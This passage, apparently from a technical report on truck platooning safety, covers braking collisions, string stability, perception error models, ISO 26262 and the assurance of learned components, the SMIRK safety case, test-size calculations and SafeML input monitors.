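| 20 m | 5.2 m/s | 15.5 m/s |
| 25 m | no collision | 17.3 m/s |
| 50 m | no collision | 22.2 m/s |

The argument holds for a follower that never reacts, and also for gaps of a metre or two. But 10 metres is a poor gap for a follower that reacts late, because it is long enough for the full speed difference to develop and much too short to stop in.

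Godbole and Lygeros (2000), in *Safety and Throughput Analysis of Automated Highway Systems*, tested the argument on whole platoons by simulating five cars travelling at 25 m/s whose leader brakes as hard as it can. Each car starts braking 0.05 seconds after the one ahead, and the cars differ in how hard they can brake. They treated impacts of up to 3 m/s as acceptable. With gaps of 1 metre, almost every emergency stop led to at least one collision, but the probability of an impact above the limit was only about 1%. With gaps of 5 metres, nearly half of the stops involved no collision, but the probability of an impact above the limit was 51%.

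Very short gaps therefore replace a few hard collisions with many soft ones, but truck platoons mostly drive with gaps of about 10 metres, where they get little of this benefit. The simulated collisions also became more severe as the platoon grew. With two or three cars, most impacts were below 3 m/s, but with five or seven, a substantial share were above that speed. A wider spread in braking ability raised the probability of a severe impact at a 1-metre gap from about 1% to 7%. Less bouncy bumpers reduced that probability.

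Godbole and Lygeros assumed cars of equal mass that stay perfectly in lane even after a collision. Both assumptions are doubtful for trucks. If a 1.5-tonne car cuts in and a 36-tonne truck runs into it at a closing speed of 6 m/s, the car's speed jumps by 5.8 m/s, assuming the two stay together. Between two cars of equal mass, the jump would be 3 m/s. A tractor-trailer can also jackknife after an impact and block the next lane.

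Trucks also vary a lot in how well they brake. *Characterizing Minimum Admissible Separation Distances in Heavy Duty Vehicle Platoons* lists road surface, slope, weight and air brake lag among the factors that determine the minimum gap. The obvious remedy is to put the truck with the longest stopping distance in front, but the chosen order may be wrong in a particular emergency. *Analysis of Variability in Heavy Truck Braking Systems* (2021), from FMCSA, the US regulator for truck and bus safety, warns that stopping distances vary even under ideal conditions.

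Even with the trucks in the right order, the RSS formula can give too short a distance. If the leader brakes at 5 m/s², the follower at 6 m/s², and the response time is 0.3 seconds, the formula gives a safe distance of zero. The follower needs about 1.4 metres, because the trucks come closest while both are still moving. The proof behind the formula assumes that the follower brakes less hard than the vehicle ahead, which is usually the cautious assumption but is false here.

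### Errors that grow down the line

A follower that brakes late or without reason also disturbs every truck behind it. String stability determines whether the disturbance dies out. Engineers break the spacing error of each vehicle into oscillations of different frequencies $\omega$ and compare neighbouring vehicles:

$|E_i(\omega)| = |H(\omega)| \cdot |E_{i-1}(\omega)|$

$E_i$ is the error of vehicle $i$, and the gain $|H|$ is the factor by which the error changes from one vehicle to the next. The platoon is string stable if the gain is at most 1 at every frequency, though some definitions require it to be below 1. With a gain of 1.1, a 2-metre error grows to about 4.3 metres after eight vehicles. With a gain of 0.9, it shrinks to about 0.9 metres.

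This condition limits the total error over time, but a collision depends on the largest error at any one moment. Li and colleagues explain that engineers mostly use the condition anyway because one on the largest error is much harder to design for. Under mild assumptions about the leader's acceleration, string stability in this sense also limits the largest error. Slow perception makes the condition harder to meet because it further delays the follower's response.

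Steering errors can also grow down the platoon. Because each truck hides obstacles from the one behind it, a late swerve by the second truck leaves the third even less distance to avoid the obstacle. Li and colleagues describe this build-up as a reason for followers to use the leader's planned path rather than plan their own.

If each follower records the path of the vehicle ahead with its own sensors and traces it, it copies that vehicle's error and adds its own. On a banked bend that pushes every vehicle 10 centimetres off the path it is tracing, the leader is 10 centimetres off the planned path, the second vehicle 20, and the tenth a metre. In their follow-up paper, Li and colleagues prove that no choice of settings for this type of controller stops the error from growing down the platoon. They also simulated 100 cars with different weights and tyres on a winding, banked road, where the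 leader's largest error was 0.55 metres and the last car's was 45.8 metres.

Nobody plans platoons of 100 trucks, but four would be enough for trouble. A truck 2.6 metres wide has 0.55 metres to spare on each side of a 3.7-metre lane, so even doubling the leader's error would put the second truck over the line. (The simulated road had much tighter bends than a motorway, so errors there should be smaller.)

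If the leader instead sends its planned path by radio and every vehicle tracks that path, the errors stop accumulating. In the same simulation, the largest error stayed between 0.54 and 0.57 metres throughout the platoon. Another method, which Li and colleagues call learn-from-predecessor, makes the errors shrink from one vehicle to the next. Each vehicle records how far it strayed at each point on the path, computes a steering correction, and sends it to the vehicle behind, which applies it at the same point. With the paper's settings and identical disturbances, each vehicle makes 53% of the error of the one ahead, so the fourth makes about 15% of the leader's. The last of the 100 cars never strayed more than 5 centimetres from the path.

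The method works for disturbances that repeat from one vehicle to the next, such as a banked road. Its advantage shrinks as the vehicles differ more from what their controllers assume, and in a 20-car simulation it disappeared when weights and tyre properties differed from the assumed values by up to 73%. It also cannot correct a shared perception error. If the camera software in every truck places the lane 30 centimetres too far to the left, and the trucks locate themselves by the lane, each will record an error of zero while driving 30 centimetres too far to the left.

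Steering tolerates delay much better than braking does, because the follower needs path information only when it reaches the place that information describes. At 80 km/h, with a 16-metre truck and a 10-metre gap, the follower gets there 1.2 seconds after the truck ahead. If braking were delayed by 1.2 seconds, the follower would travel nearly 27 metres before it began to slow.

### From error rates to collision rates

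To say how good perception has to be, a developer needs to know how often an error will meet a situation in which it matters. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, researchers at Intel and Mobileye, offer a simple model:

$\lambda = \lambda_{under}\,p_{under} + \lambda_{over}\,p_{over}$

Here $\lambda$ is the number of collisions per hour. $\lambda_{under}$ is the hourly rate of errors that understate the danger, such as a missed vehicle or a range estimate that is too long. $p_{under}$ is the probability that the traffic situation at that moment turns such an error into a collision. $\lambda_{over}$ and $p_{over}$ are the same quantities for errors that overstate the danger, such as phantom vehicles.

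If an error understates the danger, they count it only if it changes the vehicle's decision. A range error does this when the perceived gap is longer than $d_{safe}$ but the true gap is shorter. Suppose a follower with a response time of 0.3 seconds perceives a gap of 20 metres when the true gap is 12. The error does not count yet, because both gaps are longer than $d_{safe}$, which is 6.7 metres. But if the controller's target gap is 13 metres and the error stays at 8, the follower will close up until the true gap is 5 metres. The error then counts, because only the perceived gap is still longer than $d_{safe}$.

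Oboril and colleagues estimated the probability of a dangerous situation from 150 hours of drone recordings of German motorways. They looked at vehicles following another in the same lane and counted a situation as dangerous if the vehicle ahead was braking or a collision was less than five seconds away. This was true 31% of the time at 80 to 100 km/h and 12% above 130 km/h. The average over all speeds was about 20%, so roughly one serious miss in five would cause a crash. From accident statistics, they estimated that human drivers on these motorways have a crash with severe or fatal injuries about once in 130,000 hours. To achieve a rate of one such crash in 100,000 hours, a perception system could have at most one serious miss in 20,000 hours.

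Oboril and colleagues also ran an academic lidar detector on 1.4 hours of recordings and found three serious misses, lasting 17 frames in total. That implies a crash every 0.4 hours, but the figure is only an illustration because the model treats each frame as a separate miss and assumes the worst about the speed of the missed vehicles. Counting three misses instead of 17 gives 2.3 hours. The duration of the misses is more relevant to a platoon. At five frames per second, they averaged about 1.1 seconds, which is longer than a follower at 10 metres can tolerate.

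Platooning makes dangerous situations more likely because it removes the spare distance between vehicles. At 80 km/h with equal brakes, a truck 50 metres behind another can start braking up to 2.25 seconds after the leader and still stop in time. At 10 metres the limit is 0.45 seconds, including all the normal delays in computing and braking. An error that would go unnoticed in ordinary traffic can therefore cause a crash if the leader brakes hard.

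The model's definition of a dangerous situation gives an upper limit for this effect. Oboril and colleagues calculated the time to a collision by assuming that the rear vehicle might accelerate at 2 m/s². Two vehicles at equal speed are then less than five seconds from a collision whenever the gap is under 25 metres. By this definition, a follower at 10 metres is in a dangerous situation all the time rather than 20% of the time, and its perception would have to be five times as good for the same crash rate. A loaded truck cannot accelerate that fast at motorway speed, so the true factor is probably smaller. A working radio link reduces it further, because the follower receives the leader's braking signal even if its camera has not detected the leader.

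Phantom vehicles also matter more in a platoon. Oboril and colleagues left them out of their motorway calculation because a one-second phantom at 130 km/h causes a severe collision only if the vehicle behind is less than 20 metres away. Vehicles in a platoon are usually that close. If a phantom makes one truck brake at 6 m/s² for one second, and the truck 10 metres behind reacts after 1.0 second, they end up 4 metres apart. If the phantom lasts two seconds, they collide at a relative speed of about 5 m/s. V2V helps here too, since the truck behind can start braking much sooner.

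More fundamentally, the model multiplies the error rate by the probability of a dangerous situation, which is correct only if the two are independent. They probably are not independent in a platoon. A car that cuts in at 10 metres creates a dangerous situation and also looks unusual to the network, because it is partly outside the camera's view and much closer than most vehicles in the training data. If the network misses vehicles ten times as often during cut-ins as it does on average, the model will underestimate crashes from cut-ins by a factor of ten. A developer would have to measure the miss rate for cut-ins separately, at the gaps the platoon actually uses.

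## What design documents, code review and testing can show about a learned component

Before a manufacturer sells a truck, it has to establish that the electronics and software are safe enough. The industry relies on ISO 26262 for hazards caused by malfunctions. The 2011 edition applied only to passenger cars, and the 2018 edition added trucks and buses. Because nobody can count the undiscovered mistakes in a program, the standard prescribes how carefully engineers must develop software rather than setting a maximum error rate. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) describes the underlying principle that enough rigour in development should bring the risk of software failure down to an acceptable level.

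Suppose a follower has a network that reads speed signs. Each step of the standard yields something different for this network.

### From a hazard to a requirement

The work starts with a hazard analysis. Engineers list the ways a function could cause harm and rate each one by how severe the harm would be, how often the vehicle is in that situation, and whether a person could still prevent it. The ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigour. One hazard might be that the follower reads a 60 sign at a construction site as 80. Engineers can rate this hazard without knowing whether a neural network or ordinary code reads the sign, so the step works for learned components too. Removing the driver does change the result, because nobody is in the cab to brake.

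The engineers then set a safety goal, such as "the follower shall not exceed the posted limit", and break it down into system, hardware and software requirements until each is precise enough to program and test. An assessor should be able to trace any safety-related code back to the hazard it addresses. Engineers can write a good software requirement for braking, such as "command the brakes within 50 milliseconds of receiving the leader's braking message", but they cannot refine "recognize every speed sign" into one.

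Traffic regulations specify a speed sign's size, colours and digits exactly, but they describe the metal plate, and the network receives an array of pixel values. A checkable requirement would have to state which arrays contain a speed sign, including signs at dusk, half covered in snow or partly hidden by the trailer ahead. "A red ring around two black digits" does not help much, because the engineer then has to define a ring and a digit in pixels. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. In their example, an engineer defines a pedestrian by legs, arms, a torso and a head, but has no definition of those either. If somebody could write the complete definition, a programmer could implement it and the follower would not need a network.

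Developers use labelled examples instead, but Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) explain in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that these cannot replace a specification, because a training set covers only the inputs in it. A specification covers every possible input, including those nobody has thought of. ISO 26262 assumes that engineers can check each stage of development against a complete specification from the stage before. They cannot do this for the behaviour the sign network learns from its training set.

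### Reviewing the code and counting what the tests execute

The program that runs a network only loads the weights and does the arithmetic with them. A reviewer can confirm that the program does the arithmetic correctly, stays within its memory limit and produces its output in time. If someone replaced the weights file with one from a network that reads every 30 sign as 80, the truck would speed past those signs, but the code would be unchanged and a complete and competent review of it would still be valid.

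Code review is still worth doing because mistakes in the libraries and tools around a network can affect its accuracy, as Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) warn in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*. For example, a routine that scales images incorrectly could degrade every reading. They found that static analysis, which inspects code automatically without running it, can build confidence in this supporting software.

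Structural coverage has a similar limitation. It measures how much of the code the tests execute, such as the share of branches. In ordinary software, an unexecuted branch is behaviour that nobody has tested. But a typical image network performs almost the same operations on every input, so one photograph of a sign can bring coverage close to 100%. Salay and Czarnecki mention an alternative that counts how many of the network's neurons the test images activate. This measures something about the network itself, but a test set could activate every neuron without including a snow-covered sign.

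Salay and colleagues went through all 75 software techniques in the 2011 edition, 34 of which concern individual components. About 40% of those 34, including the rule against using a variable name for more than one purpose, do not apply to a learned component. Others, such as testing at the boundaries of the input range, apply unchanged, mostly because they treat the component as a closed box. Fault injection also works, since a tester can change weights at random and observe the effect. These are the researchers' judgements, and a count of techniques does not measure how much each one contributes to safety.

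In their later study, Salay and Czarnecki separate two causes of the problem and weight each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. The table gives the share of methods that remain usable.

| Situation | Verification methods | Testing methods |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but a person can interpret the implementation | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but nobody can interpret the implementation | 26% | 97% |

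A sign network has no complete specification, and people cannot interpret its weights. Most of the remaining evidence therefore has to come from testing, but engineers lack the tests they would normally derive from a specification.

Even testing fits ISO 26262 badly. The standard tolerates a small failure rate in hardware because parts fail at random, but developers can correct any software error they know about. As Salay and Czarnecki point out, every failed software test is therefore serious at any integrity level. A network that reads 99.9% of the test signs correctly may be very good, but its developers cannot correct the remaining errors one by one. They have to retrain it, which may introduce errors on signs it used to read correctly.

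Engineers also draw fault trees, which start from a hazardous event and work down through the combinations of failures that could cause it. For example, the follower might speed only if the network misreads the sign and the stored map also has the wrong limit. If the two failures are independent, the engineer multiplies their probabilities. The network's failure probability has to come from tests, whereas a brake valve's comes from records of many similar valves. The tree is more useful for working back from a tolerable accident rate to how often the network may fail, which gives the tests a target.

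### A proof about joining a platoon

Formal verification offers stronger evidence than review or testing because it proves that a program has some property in every state it can reach. *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016) applies it to the software that decides when a vehicle joins or leaves a platoon.

In their design, a vehicle asks the leader for a place in the line. The leader orders the vehicle behind that place to open its gap to about 17 metres, and then gives the new vehicle permission to join. A driver steers the joining vehicle into the gap. Automatic speed control takes over in the new lane, and automatic steering follows once the vehicle is less than 20 metres from the one ahead. The vehicle behind then closes its gap to about 5 metres.

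The program keeps a list of statements that it treats as true, such as "the leader has agreed" or "the lane change is complete", which Kamali and colleagues call beliefs. They ran a model checker, a tool that explores all the states a program can reach, on the actual code that controls the vehicle. They proved that the lane change never starts without the belief that the leader has agreed, that automatic speed control never comes on without the belief that the lane change is complete, and that automatic steering never comes on without the belief that the vehicle is close enough. Using a second tool that can handle time, they showed that joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds in a model with a leader and three followers.

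These results are valuable, and testing could not establish them for every case. But each concerns the program's beliefs, which can be false. If the camera software wrongly reports that the vehicle has reached the platoon's lane, the program adds the belief that the lane change is complete and turns on the automatic speed control. The program has then behaved exactly as proved, even though the vehicle is in the wrong lane.

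In the proofs, the reports from perception come from a simplified model of the vehicle and its surroundings, which the researchers wrote. The journal version, Kamali (2017), describes an early model that reported success after every lane change, so the verification could not reveal that the program had no plan for a failed one. Simulation exposed the problem, and the researchers corrected both the model and the program. The proofs also assume reliable radio and leave the speed and steering controllers to other methods. The verified code omitted procedures for delayed messages because they would have created more states than the tool could handle.

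This kind of proof is much harder to obtain for the perception network itself. Researchers can prove pointwise robustness, which means that small changes to the pixels of one particular image will not change the network's answer. This does not show whether the answer is right or how the network handles other images. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that pointwise robustness provides no evidence that a whole system is robust, and that it may be impossible to verify that vision networks have the properties that matter for safety. More powerful proof tools would not be enough, because nobody has written down the statement to prove.

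### Specifying the data instead of the behaviour

Engineers can adapt much of this work to learned components, which is the best reply to the criticism so far. They may be unable to define a speed sign in pixels, but they can specify which signs, distances, angles and weather the data must include, and check that the data include them. Salay and Czarnecki propose this along with partial specifications, which are conditions that every correct output must meet. For the sign network, these might include that the reading stays the same when the sign moves a few pixels to the right, and that the reading is a speed limit that exists in that country.

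Salay and colleagues also propose using a network only where necessary. A programmer can specify "detect obstacles within 10 metres" and implement it with radar or lidar, whereas "detect all pedestrians" needs machine learning. In a following vehicle, ordinary code could detect that something has entered the gap, and a network would only identify it. They advise against end-to-end designs, in which one network turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands. The proofs about joining a platoon were possible because the decision software was separate from perception.

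Under ISO 21448, published in 2022, engineers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun, that could make a correctly built function dangerous. They test the function in the dangerous scenarios they know of, search for unknown ones, and estimate the remaining risk. If the risk is too high, they change the function and repeat the process.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) covers safety requirements for AI in road vehicles, the quality and completeness of data, testing, measures to contain failures, and the evidence for a safety argument. UL Solutions, a certification company, gives the example of an animal species missing from the training data. This is a gap in the data specification, and the error appears when such an animal walks onto the road. The approach explains the failure after it happens, but can only prevent it if somebody thinks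 of the animal in advance. ISO/PAS 8800 concentrates on machine learning but doesn't go into particular methods such as deep neural networks, so developers have to work out many details themselves. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025), from the British standards body BSI, helps by working through an object detector. By February 2026, ISO had marked the 2024 edition for revision.

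UL 4600, an American standard whose third edition appeared in 2023, is for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case and lists the topics the case must address, but leaves the developer to justify what counts as safe enough. It also requires the developer to keep measuring safety after release.

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, is more specific about how to build the argument for a learned component. Its six stages cover the component's role in the system, its safety requirements, the data, the training, independent testing, and integration into the vehicle. Together they produce 34 documents and other pieces of evidence.

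### A complete safety case for a pedestrian detector

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) uses AMLAS and a draft of ISO 21448 to build a complete, public safety case for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in a simulator. When SMIRK's radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A separate anomaly detector then rejects images that differ too much from the training data.

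The safety case is long even though the operating conditions are about as easy as possible: a country road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian. In their hazard analysis, Borg and colleagues identified missed pedestrians and braking for no reason. They rated a missed pedestrian as highly controllable because the driver can still brake, an assumption that would fail in a driverless follower. They derived performance requirements from these hazards, then data requirements from the performance requirements. The images had to include pedestrians 10 to 100 metres away, at every angle, from standing still to running at 15 km/h, and partly hidden to varying degrees.

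The independent tests used about 209,000 images. The pedestrians were a woman in business clothes, a child and a construction worker, none of whom appeared in the training data. The network alone produced false detections in 0.21% of images within 80 metres, above the limit of 0.1%. Adding the anomaly detector cut the rate to 0.015%, but the detector also rejected real pedestrians. Misses within 50 metres rose from 165 to 2,927 (0.18% to 3.2% of the images). This was under the limit of 7%, so SMIRK passed.

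SMIRK's pass depends heavily on the limits chosen. When Borg and colleagues set out the requirements, they allow SMIRK to miss a pedestrian in two or more of five consecutive frames in at most 1% of sequences, but when they report the results, they use a limit of 3%. The measured rate was 2.3%, which meets only the looser limit. They also took one of the main targets, 93% accuracy within 80 metres, from an example in the AMLAS guidance and then checked that it worked for SMIRK. A target derived from an acceptable number of collisions could be much stricter.

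An average can also obscure poor results on the hardest cases. The complete system missed 22% of the partly hidden pedestrians, but these appeared in only 1,031 of the test images and barely affected the total. Partly hidden objects would be far more common in a platoon, where the vehicle ahead blocks much of the view. The anomaly detector also could not reliably distinguish cylinders from pedestrians at close range, which Borg and colleagues attribute to a shortage of close-up training images. They therefore switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away. In a platoon, the vehicle ahead would always be at about that distance from the follower's camera.

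Finally, they tested the whole system in 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians. It started braking at the first opportunity in all of them and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s. The system detected the pedestrian, but too late for braking to help, and the car hit them at almost full speed.

SMIRK is good evidence that developers can carry out the adapted process and that the process exposes weaknesses a code review would miss. It is much weaker evidence about real roads. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated scenes contain only what they put there, and that little besides the clouds varies on its own.

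### What regulators require before sale

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards. The federal regulator does not approve a perception network before sale, but it can investigate afterwards and order a recall. States set their own rules for operating automated trucks, and many have exempted platoons from their following-distance laws.

The European Union and many other countries use type approval, in which an authority must approve each type of vehicle before a manufacturer can sell it. Under UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, and the EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles (2022/1426), the authority examines the manufacturer's safety documentation and tests the vehicle. The EU's AI Act leaves vehicles to type-approval law rather than applying its requirements for high-risk systems to them directly.

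The EU's 2022 regulation suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation as a possible safety target for a whole automated driving system. To use such a target, a developer must work out how much of that risk the perception component may contribute, then show that the component stays within that share.

### How much testing a low failure rate takes

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, provide a bound for this purpose:

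$p_{unsafe} \le p_{in}(1 - p_{out}) + p_{out}$

Here $p_{unsafe}$ is the probability that the component makes a dangerous error on a given use. $p_{out}$ is the probability that the input is out of scope, meaning outside the conditions for which the developer tested the component. $p_{in}$ is the probability of a dangerous error on an in-scope input. Testing can estimate $p_{in}$, but nobody can collect a representative sample of out-of-scope inputs. Kläs and colleagues therefore assume the worst case, in which every out-of-scope input causes a dangerous error.

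In their example, a network has to recognize stop signs on public roads in Germany, and it may miss at most 0.2% of them ($p_{unsafe} \le 0.002$). The vehicle might cross into France, or Germany might change the design of the sign. If such cases make up 0.05% of uses, the network may miss at most

$\dfrac{0.002 - 0.0005}{1 - 0.0005} \approx 0.0015$

of the signs that are in scope. If out-of-scope cases made up 0.3% of uses, the bound would exceed the target even with a perfect test result. More testing could not fix this. The developer would have to find a better estimate of $p_{out}$ or a way to keep the vehicle within its scope.

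The number of tests follows from a short calculation. If a network fails with probability $p$ on each independent trial, the chance that it passes $n$ trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below $p$, this chance must be at most 5%, which gives

$n \ge \dfrac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \dfrac{3}{p}$

For $p = 0.0015$, the network must recognize about 2,000 stop signs without a miss, or about 6,100 at the 99.99% confidence that Kläs and colleagues use. A larger test can allow some misses. With 100,000 images and a limit of 0.002, they calculate that the network passes if it misses fewer than 149 signs. If one label in a thousand is wrong, it must miss fewer than 64, because each wrong label could hide a dangerous error.

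Those tests are easy to run, but 0.0015 is a very high failure rate for a road vehicle. At that rate, a truck that passes 100 such signs a day would miss about one a week. The table applies the same calculation to hours of driving, at 95% confidence.

| Claim: at most one failure in | Failure-free driving needed | Distance at 80 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 17 hours | 50 hours | 4,000 km |
| 20,000 hours | 60,000 hours | 4.8 million km |
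| 100,000 hours | 300,000 hours | 24 million km |
| 10 million hours | 30 million hours | 2.4 billion km |

The Interstate 70 trucks in Ohio had driven close to 50 hours in formation. Even with no serious perception errors, that would support only a claim of fewer than one error in 17 hours. Oboril and colleagues' motorway model allowed at most one serious miss in 20,000 hours. A fleet of 100 trucks driving ten hours a day could collect the 60,000 hours without a serious miss needed to show this in two months. The same fleet would need more than 80 years to demonstrate the EU's figure of one death in 10 million hours. One failure would raise the number of hours required, which for serious misses would go from 60,000 to about 95,000.

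The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, but consecutive video frames are not. SMIRK's 209,000 test images came from fewer than 1,900 simulated scenes with three human figures, so they provide much less evidence than 209,000 independent trials would. The trials must also resemble actual use. For example, two months of summer driving could support a claim about driving in summer but not in snow.

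Salay and colleagues note that training can produce a different network even from the same data, so a developer cannot assume that earlier test results hold for a retrained version. Replaying recorded drives through the new network is faster than repeating the drives, but only recordings kept out of the training data count as evidence. Developers will want to train on the recordings in which the old network failed, and those recordings can then no longer serve as evidence.

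### What must be left to operation

Detecting errors while the vehicle is driving can reduce what the developer has to prove through testing. Kläs and colleagues suppose that a runtime check catches 85 of about 200 dangerous errors in a test, which allows them to claim that it catches at least 30%. The acceptable miss rate for in-scope signs then rises from 0.0015 to 0.0021, or to 0.0025 if the vehicle also uses GPS to detect when it has left Germany. The developer can estimate these benefits before deployment, but gets them only if the checks work on the road.

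They are much more cautious about general detectors of unfamiliar inputs. Measuring how many out-of-scope inputs such a detector catches would require a representative sample of them, which was missing in the first place. They recommend using these detectors as a last line of defence, without quantifying their benefit in the safety case. Certifying a monitor can therefore be as difficult as certifying the network it checks.

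The value of $p_{out}$ also changes after release. Kläs and colleagues model it as rising over time, because signs, buildings and vehicles gradually diverge from those in the test data. A safety case can therefore become unsound after release even if the truck has not changed.

Other facts are unavailable in advance, such as whether spray is covering the camera, whether the radio link is working, and how heavily loaded the truck ahead is. Engineers can decide beforehand how the follower should respond to each, and can even prepare a safety certificate with conditions for the truck to check on the road. But the follower still needs a way to detect when the lane is no longer visible to its camera.

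## Monitors that judge a network's input and confidence

A following vehicle has no labels for its camera images while driving, so it cannot compare its network's output with the correct answer. It can check whether the images resemble the training data and how confident the network is. Both checks are indirect, because a network can interpret an unfamiliar image correctly and a familiar one incorrectly. They are attractive because they need no second sensor or radio link.

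### SafeML, step by step

*SafeML* (Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues, 2020) proposes an input check for classifiers, which are networks that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. The speed-sign network's classes are the 30 sign, the 60 sign and so on.

Before deployment, the developer sorts the training images by class and stores the distribution of values in each class, usually as a cumulative curve, which gives the share of training values at or below any value $x$. On the road, the monitor collects images in a buffer. These images have no labels, so the monitor sorts them by the class the network predicts and compares each group with the stored data for that class. For example, if the network classifies a sign as 80, the monitor measures how far the image is from the training images of 80 signs.

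If the distance is small, the vehicle uses the network's output. If it is slightly above a threshold, the monitor collects more images. If it is far above, another system or a person has to take over. *Towards Improving Confidence in Autonomous Vehicle Software* (Aslansefat, Kabir and colleagues, 2021) suggests a remote operator for vehicles without a steering wheel. It also suggests that a vehicle could use data from nearby vehicles or a stored map when confidence is low.

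SafeML can use several measures of distance. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest vertical difference between two cumulative curves. The Wasserstein distance is the area between them, or more generally

$W(P,Q) = \inf_{\gamma} \int |x-y| \, d\gamma(x,y)$

If $P$ and $Q$ are pictured as two equal heaps of sand, each $\gamma$ is a plan for moving the first heap to form the second, and $W$ is the average distance the sand travels under the best plan. For two samples of equal size, the best plan pairs the values in order, smallest with smallest and so on. For example, if three brightness values from the training data are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and three from the road are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, the differences are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, so the distance is 0.5/3, or about 0.167.

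Two samples from the same source also differ by chance, and resampling shows by how much:

$p = \dfrac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbf{1}\left[\,W(X_b^*, X_{train}) \ge W(\hat{X}, X_{train})\,\right]$

Here $\hat{X}$ is the data from the road, and each $X_b^*$ is one of $B$ artificial samples that the computer draws as if nothing had changed. The bracket is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. The p-value is the share of artificial samples at least as far from the training data as the road data are. A small value means chance is a poor explanation for the distance.

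The six brightness values can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, and every division gives a distance of at least 0.167. So $p = 1$, and these values are no evidence of a change. Groups of three could never give strong evidence, because even the most extreme division appears twice among the 20 (with the groups swapped), so $p$ cannot fall below 0.1.

*Limit distribution theory for smooth p-Wasserstein distances* (2022) proves, for a smoothed version of the distance, that drawing both groups of artificial samples from the pooled data, as in the example above, gives the right answer in large samples. Drawing each group from its own original data does not give the right answer, even in large samples.

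A small distance also does not guarantee that the classifier is accurate. In one of their first tests, on an artificial dataset, Aslansefat and colleagues estimated from the distances that a simple linear classifier was 76% to 99% accurate, depending on the measure, when its actual accuracy was as low as 51%. The estimates for better classifiers were much closer. The 2021 version therefore requires the classifier to pass an ordinary accuracy test first.

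### One image or a batch

For images, Aslansefat and colleagues used the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public collection of photographs of 43 kinds of sign. They scaled each photograph to 30 by 30 pixels, which gives 900 values for each of the three colours. With 15 images in the buffer, the monitor compares the values at each pixel position with the training values at that position. It runs 1,000 resamples and discards any distance with a p-value of 0.05 or more. This removes much of the noise, but about 135 of the 2,700 comparisons should still pass by chance even if nothing has changed.

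Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, include a monitor that checks one image at a time in a larger model of a platoon. It computes a p-value for each of three colours. By their formula, it raises an alarm if any of the three values is 0.01 or less, but their text also says that all three colours must deviate, which would be a much less sensitive rule. The monitor raised an alarm for a dark, low-contrast 70 sign that the network had classified as 60, and for an 80 sign that it had classified as 120.

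These examples show that the check can work, but not how often it does, because Arshadizadeh and colleagues concentrated on images that the network had misread. In a table of ten cases, the monitor flagged eight, including two that the network had read correctly. The researchers regard such false alarms as harmless because the vehicle only falls back to a safer mode. That is reasonable for an occasional alarm, but frequent alarms would keep opening the platoon's gaps, and it would lose the fuel savings that platooning is meant to provide.

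A single photograph has one exposure and one background, while the training data for a class mix bright and dark scenes. If the artificial samples consist of pixels drawn from many photographs, almost any single photograph will look abnormal by comparison. Drawing whole photographs instead of separate pixels avoids this problem.

A batch gives a more stable comparison but takes time to fill. At 30 frames per second and 80 km/h:

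| Images in the batch | Time to fill | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | one frame | 0.7 m |
| 15 | 0.5 s | 11 m |
| 50 | 1.7 s | 37 m |
| 120 | 4 s | 89 m |

A follower 10 metres behind a trailer has a roadside sign in view for about 1.7 seconds, long enough to fill a batch of 50 images at most. A rolling buffer, which drops the oldest image when a new one arrives, gives a new result at every frame. But after a sudden change, such as spray covering the lens, a buffer of 120 images still holds mostly old ones for two seconds. Aslansefat and colleagues acknowledge that their method may handle sudden shifts poorly and cannot be used when there is too little time to respond.

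### How many images, and how large a distance

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a change that is really there. Engineers can fix the power they want and calculate how many samples they need. In the textbook case of comparing two averages, with a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, each group needs about

$n \approx \dfrac{16}{d^2}$

values, where $d$ is the size of the change in standard deviations. A change of half a standard deviation takes about 64 values, and a change half that size takes about 250.

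Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022) applied power analysis to SafeML in *Keep your Distance*. They simulated a car with safe, moderate and dangerous driving styles and trained classifiers on the resulting data. They multiplied the largest sample size they calculated, 91, by 1.3 as a margin and settled on 120 frames, or four seconds of driving. Their later study, *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate* (2023), used a method that makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution and got 140 for the same data. Both figures are probably too low for video, because consecutive frames are not independent.

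To set the threshold in their 2022 study, Farhad and colleagues started from the distance between the training data and the test data that the classifier got wrong. This distance was roughly four times the distance for data it got right, which supports the basic idea of SafeML. They then raised the threshold in steps of 0.1 standard deviations and counted correct and false alarms. For the moderate driving style, they found a workable threshold with every measure except Kolmogorov–Smirnov. The balance between correct and false alarms was far worse for the dangerous style.

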